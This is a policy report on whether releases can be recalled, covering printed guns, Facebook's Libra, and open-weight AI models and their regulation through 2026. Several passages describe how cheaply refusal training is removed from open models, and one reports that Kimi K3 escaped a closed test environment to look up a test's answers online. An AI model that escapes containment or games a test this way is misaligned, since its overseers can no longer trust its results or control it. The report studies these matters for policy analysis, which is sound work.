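Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that its files were speech, as Bernstein had argued about encryption. A trial court refused to let it publish while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in 2016 by two votes to one, citing national security, without settling the free-speech question. In June 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to permit publication and to pay nearly $40,000 of the group's costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued, and a federal judge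 in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, a day before the planned relaunch. Defense Distributed had put files online a few days earlier.

Gun owners are one of the most powerful groups in American politics, but few of them wanted a plastic pistol when they could buy a better one in a shop. On the day of the ruling, President Trump wrote that he had spoken to the National Rifle Association and that selling such guns to the public "doesn't seem to make much sense!"

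In 2020 the government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print files for a gun, frame or receiver on the open internet. An appeals court let the change take full effect in 2021. The export rule doesn't stop Americans from sharing files within the country, although New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute them to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. Governments can enforce such rules against identifiable companies, but the rules have had little effect on anonymous designers, whose files circulate through chat groups and hosting sites. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that needs no commercially made gun parts. He intended it for people in countries with strict gun laws, and rebels in Myanmar have used it against the army.

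Governments have had more success in punishing what people do with the files. A Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison in 2014 for making printed guns. American federal law is much more permissive, since most adults may make a gun for their own use without a licence or serial number. But it is a crime for a convicted felon to possess a gun, and for anyone to sell guns as a business without a licence, make a gun that metal detectors can't find, or print a part that turns a pistol into a machine gun.

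### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Most untraceable guns in the United States came from kits, which were easier to use than a printer. The buyer received a nearly finished frame and the other parts, drilled a few holes and assembled the gun. Sellers claimed that a kit was not yet a firearm, so they did not have to check buyers' backgrounds or stamp serial numbers. Police asked federal investigators to trace about 1,600 home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

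The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives ruled that this included kits that a buyer could readily turn into a working gun. Defense Distributed joined the lawsuit against the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule on 26 March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch's opinion describes a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", from which a beginner had made a pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. He observed that people call a boxed set of parts from IKEA a table, and he applied the same reasoning to the kit.

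The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid for every kit, so the Court needed to find only that the act covered some of them. It left harder cases for later and did not consider computer files. The ruling lets regulators control access through kit sellers, which should limit casual use, but a patient person with a printer can still avoid those sellers. Such evasion matters more for guns than for taxis, because one user can do terrible harm. In December 2024 police said that the man accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, was carrying a partly printed pistol.

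### Libra asks first

Facebook took the opposite approach from Uber with its Libra currency, which it announced about a year before the planned launch. David Marcus, who led the project, promised Congress in July 2019 that Facebook would not offer Libra until it had resolved regulators' concerns and obtained the necessary approvals. Officials could therefore block Libra before anyone owned it and had a reason to defend it.

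The Libra project made a series of concessions. In April 2020 it largely abandoned its plan for a coin backed by several currencies in favour of coins each tied to a single currency. It was later renamed Diem and moved its main operations from Switzerland to the United States. When it shut down, its chief executive said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

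Asking first was only one reason for the failure. Facebook was unpopular in Washington after a series of privacy scandals, and central banks took the idea of a private world currency seriously. Launching without permission might not have worked either. Pollman and Barry note that running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, which had already made payment companies cautious, and partners such as Visa had large lawful businesses to protect.

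Tether, however, had been issuing dollar tokens since 2014 without waiting for a law on stablecoins. Congress passed one in 2025, after heavy political spending by the cryptocurrency industry. By then, stablecoins had millions of users and more than $200 billion in circulation. The law licensed a product much like the one Facebook had sought permission to launch.

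## Open-weight AI models, 2019 to 2026: what a release makes permanent

Facebook asked permission to launch Libra and never launched it. Less than four years after announcing Libra, the company, by then called Meta, lost control of its language model LLaMA. Meta offered the model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the files were already spreading through BitTorrent.

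The files contained numbers. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, represents them as numbers, and puts those through a long series of multiplications and additions that ends with a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights over and over to make the right token more probable. For each weight *w*, one adjustment is

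new *w* = *w* − (step size × how fast the error rises as *w* rises).

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. If a weight is 0.50, the error rises at a rate of 2 as the weight increases, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The weights store whatever the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has them can continue training the model on other examples, known as fine-tuning, for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

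*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers of open-weight models, which people often call "open source", keep the training data and much of the code to themselves. None of the sixteen notable releases covered by Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore copy and modify such a model, but they can't retrain it from scratch. Volunteers used PGP's source code to write its next version, but people who want a much better open model usually have to wait for a company to publish one.

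### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can respond to trouble in several ways, and a download removes them.

| Problem | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| A user plans a crime with it | The developer can notice and close the account | The developer never sees the requests |
| People find a way round a filter | The developer can replace the filter for everyone | The user can switch the filter off |
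| The model behaves badly | The developer can restore an earlier version | The copy keeps working as before |
| The model is too dangerous to offer | The developer can retire it | The user can keep it and pass it on |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

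Problems do turn up after release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a test's answers online. Moonshot could improve the next model, but it could not recall the weights people already had.

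Users also benefit from the developer's loss of control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has a team that relies on open weights for some of its safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run an open model privately, without sending data to its developer, and can build on it knowing that nobody will alter or withdraw it. That assurance may matter a great deal to a hospital that has carefully tested a model.

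Developers try to keep some control over released models through licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who has helped build open models, lists the usual conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, although it has no obvious way to do so when a copy is on a disconnected computer. Courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

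AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer who removes a download to slow a model's spread can also publish a safer replacement, so that people have less reason to look for the old one. RSA Data Security's free toolkit similarly gave people less reason to look for the infringing version of PGP.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI deliberately released GPT-2, the best-known early open-weight model, in stages. When it announced the model in February 2019, the full version had 1.5 billion weights and could write passable news stories. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI described the staged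 release as an experiment in how researchers should publish risky work, and if anything, it gave governments more time to act.

GPT-2 also showed how little one company's caution could achieve. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy of the model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

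Meta said it created LLaMA to help researchers who could not afford to train a large model, and it restricted access to prevent misuse. It therefore did not intend the model to become public, but a leak was foreseeable because any one of the many researchers with the file could share it. The leaker's reasons are unclear.

Meta then adopted openness as a strategy. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. Lambert describes this kind of reasoning as commoditising a complement, where a company gains when something its own products need becomes cheap. Zuckerberg argued publicly that governments should support open models, which is ordinary lobbying rather than a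 secret effort to release models before a ban.

The French company Mistral comes closest to looking as if it released a model to preempt regulation. On 8 December 2023, it posted a magnet link to the weights of its Mixtral model on X without explanation. Late that night, European negotiators reached agreement on the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models Mistral had lobbied to weaken.

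The coincidence is striking, but it's weak evidence. Mistral had already released its first model by magnet link in September. It also announced a large funding round within days of the Mixtral release, so it had a commercial reason to want attention that week. Mistral publicly argued that without open models, a few American companies would dominate the technology. The Act was not about to forbid publishing weights, so Mistral didn't face the kind of deadline Zimmermann thought he faced.

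In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under a licence that allowed almost any use. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, while publishing earns respect and attracts talented engineers. National policy may have helped, since the Chinese government has promoted open-source software since at least 2021, and Liang attended a meeting with China's premier on the day R1 came out. The meeting shows that officials were interested in DeepSeek, but not that they asked for the release.

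R1 put pressure on OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since GPT-2. Within two weeks of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025, two weeks after the White House called for more American open models, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes. It said it wanted to serve customers who run models on their own machines, help people in poorer countries, and have the world build on American technology.

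Altman had delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. On one test of practical biology knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But other open models did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, and released it. The decision rested on marginal risk, which depended on what Chinese companies had already published.

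### The models of late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most capable open-weight model as of 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo as the most capable American one. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own website and paid service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that this let anyone deploy the company's flagship independently. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

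Commercial motives are easy to see here. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* leads with the model's scores against the best American products, and a free download advertises the paid service. The revenue condition in K3's licence protects that service from large hosting companies that might otherwise undercut it. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money from a model it gives away. This report infers these motives from how the companies do business, and they are enough to explain what both companies did without a political motive.

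Some supporters of open models have political aims. Lambert lists scientific progress and commercial interest among their reasons, along with a fear of concentrated power and a belief that nobody should control such an important technology. The last two resemble the cypherpunks' views, but neither is evidence that a particular release was meant to preempt regulation.

OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek gave public reasons for their releases that concern customers, reputation, research and national standing. Those statements don't show what their executives discussed privately, and a company that negotiates with regulators has good reason not to announce that it is trying to act before they can impose rules. Zimmermann, a lone programmer, had much less to lose by being frank. Based on the stated motives alone, calling any of the companies' releases preemptive would be a guess. All of them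 were irreversible deployments, including GPT-2 once its staged release was complete.

### Removing safeguards

Developers of open models commonly use two safeguards. One is a separate program that checks requests and answers, but users can leave it out. The other is training the model to refuse harmful requests.

Refusal training can be undone quickly and for little money. Tests by the *Financial Times* in May 2026 removed the safeguards within minutes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

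Refusal training fails in this way because it mostly changes a model's behavior without removing the underlying information. Toh and Jain point out that even if a developer tests a model thoroughly before release, those tests cover the original and not the versions that other people make from it.

A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, removing documents about topics relevant to biological weapons from the training data of some. The filtered models resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, which AISI describes as more than ten times better than defences added after training. Their abilities on unrelated subjects did not measurably suffer.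 The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

Those results have important limits:

- **Supplied information.** A filtered model could still use dangerous material if somebody put it in the request or connected the model to a search tool.
- **Determined attackers.** Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Filtering raises the cost of doing so.
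- **Scale.** Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and researchers don't know whether larger models need more thorough filtering.
- **Subject.** Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science. It has done little to prevent toxic language or to remove narrow scientific topics.

Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They suspect the details of the method matter, but developers publish too little about how much they filter for anyone to compare the results properly.

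Hacking is a harder subject to filter than biology because the same knowledge helps people to write and defend software. Moonshot tried it with K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, saying that it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
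|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. That put the released model below DeepSeek's rival open model instead of above it, so Moonshot arguably kept its promise. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and leaving material out of the new training could not remove what K3 had already learned.

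AISI's researchers consider data filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for open models. In such an audit, testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An audit doesn't make a model safer, but it can give the developer a reason not to publish the weights while that is still possible.

### How far open models trail

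A published model stays available even after newer models surpass it. Raschka compared open and closed models on a common scale of general ability. For each open model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
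| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These five figures show no steady trend. The lag grows every day until another open model comes out, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. The measure leaves out models that companies have built but not released, which makes open models look closer to the real frontier than they are. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average gap at about four months.

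The gap on dangerous skills matters more to regulators. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older.

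AISI gave the network test less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. It thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warned that the estimate could not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

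AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, while K3 never achieved it.

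A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models have just improved quickly. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations and is little evidence of how K3 would do against a bank.

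AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A four-month gap is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace old software.

The gap also limits how much any one release makes permanent. If a government had stopped Moonshot from publishing anything after K3, a model that solves a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test would have remained available for good, but the one released three months later, which solves four-fifths of them, would not have come out. Nobody outside Moonshot could have reproduced the extra training from K3's weights without a great deal of computing power and data. Stopping the next version of PGP would have achieved much less, because the version already in circulation did nearly everything its users needed.

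This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as people repair the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way, so a model that crossed a serious capability threshold in biology would remain dangerous however capable newer models became.

People also keep using old models long after better ones appear. A Hugging Face analysis summarised in news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that none of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models was from 2026. This may be partly because businesses rarely replace something that works.

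### What it costs to run one

Anyone who has a copy of Kimi K3 also needs a computer with enough memory to use it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, each stored in roughly half a byte, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes. To answer at a reasonable speed, the computer has to hold all the weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the multiplication.

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, describes running the model on Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty of them would barely hold the weights. The software also has to divide the model evenly between the chips, which in this setup allows 16 or 32 but nothing in between. Sixteen are too few, so the company used 32 at $64 an hour, or $2 per GPU, a reduced rate for machines that it can take back at short notice.

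By comparison, Qwen3.8-27B is a small model, with about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they need 54 gigabytes, which fits on one of the same GPUs. The model received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 1,560 GB | about 54 GB |
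| H100 GPUs | 32 | 1 |
| Cost per hour | $64 | $2 |
| Cost of running for 30 days | $46,080 | $1,440 |

If the small model's weights were stored at half a byte each, like K3's, they would need only about 14 gigabytes, and the model could run on a good gaming computer. Nobody can shrink K3 that far without ruining it. Newer chips reduce the number of machines K3 needs, but those machines are still expensive. *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program that runs models, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup with 16 GPUs from an intermediate generation.

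Sharing makes the large model affordable. Hyperstack's cluster could handle up to 49 short conversations at once, which at full capacity would cost about $1.31 an hour each. One person using the cluster alone would pay $64 an hour. Most people who use the largest open models therefore probably do so through a website or a hosting company, although figures that separate hosted from private use are hard to find. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of all AI use but only 4% of the revenue.

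A company that hosts an open-weight model has much of the control that a developer has over a closed one. It can keep records, add filters, close accounts and stop offering the model. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights remained available to anyone who could run them.

However, hardware costs are a weak defence against serious criminals. Ten hours on Hyperstack's cluster would cost $640, and many attacks would need less. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. Renting GPUs does leave an account and a payment record with a cloud company, but the company sees only that a customer is running a large program. It would have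 to watch closely to learn what the program was for, which makes it one of Kraakman's chaperones.

Small models don't need such a company. An ordinary laptop can run those with fewer than a billion weights, which make up 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to news.baeke.info. These models are much less capable than the ones that worry AISI.

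## Attempts to regulate open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

When European legislators negotiated the first binding rules for large AI models in 2023, LLaMA was already circulating on BitTorrent, and no law could recall it. But when lawmakers explained their later treatment of open-weight models, they mostly gave reasons other than early releases like this one.

### The first decisions, 2023 to 2025

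The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and explain their models to firms that build on them. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if the weights are open. A common estimate of training effort is

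operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in the training data.

This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, which used all 405 billion weights on each of about 15.6 trillion training tokens. That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses only 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, although R1 rivalled OpenAI's best public model. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after somebody notices it.

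The Commission narrowed the exemption in July 2025. Under its guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it limits use to research or requires large companies to get separate permission. That seems to disqualify Meta's Llama licences and the licence for Kimi K3.

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by citing open models' contributions to research, innovation and economic growth. France, Germany and Italy had also resisted binding rules on such models, partly to protect European companies like Mistral. Neither reason depends on released models being impossible to recall. The preamble mentions irreversibility only as a reason to act sooner. It states that developers planning an open release of a systemic-risk model should notify the Commission early, because enforcing the rules may be harder after release.

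In October 2023, US President Biden ordered a study of AI models with widely available weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for comments the following February. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a comment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) wrote that rising costs and secrecy might cause open models to fall further behind closed ones. AISI later found that the gap in hacking ability, at least, was shrinking.

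The NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised against restrictions for the time being. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor new models and prepare to act. It assessed how much danger an open model added to what people could already use, so existing releases formed part of the baseline. This was not legal foreclosure, because the agency kept the option of restricting later models.

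California came closer to a strict law with Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and would have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Wiener then limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, which was the only part of the bill that changed because of irreversibility.

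Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used them. Meta, Google, OpenAI and many investors had opposed the bill, as had researchers and start-ups that depended on open models. Earlier open releases may therefore have contributed to the veto by creating a group with a stake in opposing the bill, though Newsom did not give this as a reason. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no exemption for open weights.

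Existing open releases most clearly affected a federal export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule excluded open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The White House said that closed models weaker than the best open ones were also exempt. Each stronger open release would therefore have shrunk the set of closed models the rule covered. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion of open-weight models for leaving most open-source AI development outside the export regime.

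The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule created too much paperwork and offended friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Open weights played no part in the decision.

### Washington from June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that officials cited a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review wrote that a secret letter "effectively withdrew a technology globally".

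The order's legal basis is uncertain. Export rules plainly cover sending someone a file, but a person who queries a hosted model receives only an answer. According to Lawfare, it is far from clear that such remote use is an export.

The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use, and advertised access without borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The letter had cut off every customer in the world from two American models. GLM-5.2 couldn't be withdrawn this way because its weights were already public. The order can't have caused the release, since a model of that kind takes more than a day to prepare, but it gave foreign customers a very good reason to want open-weight models.

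R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models is ceding ground to China, and puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Such comparisons depend heavily on the test. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by months on hacking.

By July, according to press reports, some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In response, more than 250 organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as Uber, Coinbase and Andreessen Horowitz, which had been involved in earlier disputes over regulation.

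The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would harm competition or drive innovation overseas. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they didn't claim that restriction was impossible. They based their case on the benefits of open models, arguing that businesses can adapt them without depending on one supplier and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They also argued that closed models can fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot see.

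The letter's signatories are the best evidence so far that open weights have a constituency. Many of the firms that signed host open models, rent out the computers that run them or build products on them. It is unknown whether the letter changed any official's mind.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic's statement calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that keeping Chinese models out of legitimate American businesses would not stop criminals from using them. Amodei asked for three other measures:

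- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's;
- mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal because free models compete with its products, and a test that open models tended to fail would work much like a ban on the strongest open models. But the proposal would also apply to Anthropic, and would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities produce.

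The Trump administration was already moving towards testing new models. Its voluntary review reportedly left out open-weight ones, which would be an odd gap, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model if the review misses something but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Congress has considered both measures to promote open models and measures that could restrict them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

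Three stronger bills had been proposed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

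Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, an open model published the day before those measures took effect could match closed models released 11 to 14 months after the bill became law. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

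### Beijing's draft controls

Chinese policy was unsettled too. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options included barring public release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days after the Reuters report. The next day, in a speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for monitoring and emergency response systems.

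No public evidence shows that Moonshot hurried K3's release to preempt a ban, though a company that feared one might well have done so. Moonshot was not among the companies that Reuters named.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, the controls would cover large models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, have more than 2 trillion weights, or rank in the global top ten for capability (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold. The proposal would also ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data".

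Companies had to start registering some exports immediately, while the public could comment until 15 November. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source releases and exempted technology that is already public, as well as access through websites, apps and other hosted services.

The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of American practice. The US government exempted published weights in January 2025 and cut off a hosted service in June 2026. The Chinese draft would leave hosted services alone, because the company can switch them off later, but would require permission before anyone hands over model weights, which nobody can take back. This design is much better for a government worried about irreversibility.

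CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interpreted the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. Chinese companies could still release open weights as of early November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered and received permission for open release, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro nearly three weeks after registration began. The ministry can still refuse later releases.

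### "The models are already public"

Opponents of any restriction commonly argue that capable models are already public and that no government can recall them, so anyone who wants to misuse a model can use one of those. Restricting new releases, they argue, would prevent no harm and would deprive honest users of better tools. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that supporters of open weights also credit them with speeding up AI development and helping to crowdsource security issues.

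The argument's first step, that nobody can recall public models, is correct. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on possessing models that people have already downloaded would probably be unenforceable in practice. A law against possessing Kimi K3, for example, would be about as enforceable as the order against DeCSS.

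The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because a new model can be more useful for harm than an old one. Kimi K3's successor, for example, was much better at hacking. The futility argument therefore applies only to released copies, not to more capable models that are still on a developer's computers.

The argument that it is too late to restrict open weights can also be repeated after every release. In January 2023, a regulator who proposed restricting them would have had no serious harm to cite. A month later LLaMA was public, and it was too late to restrict that model. Anyone who accepts this as a reason not to restrict the next model will have to accept it again for the one after, and each model will be more capable than the last.

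A better version of the argument is that a restriction on the next model, even if it worked perfectly, might do too little good to justify the burden. The model might add only a little danger, or someone abroad might publish an equivalent within weeks. Both are questions of fact, and the answers can differ from one model to the next.

### Would foreign developers publish anyway?

In September 2026, Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A US law that stopped American companies from publishing model weights would not have prevented any of those releases. It might have increased use of the Chinese models, since developers who wanted to run a model themselves would have had fewer alternatives.

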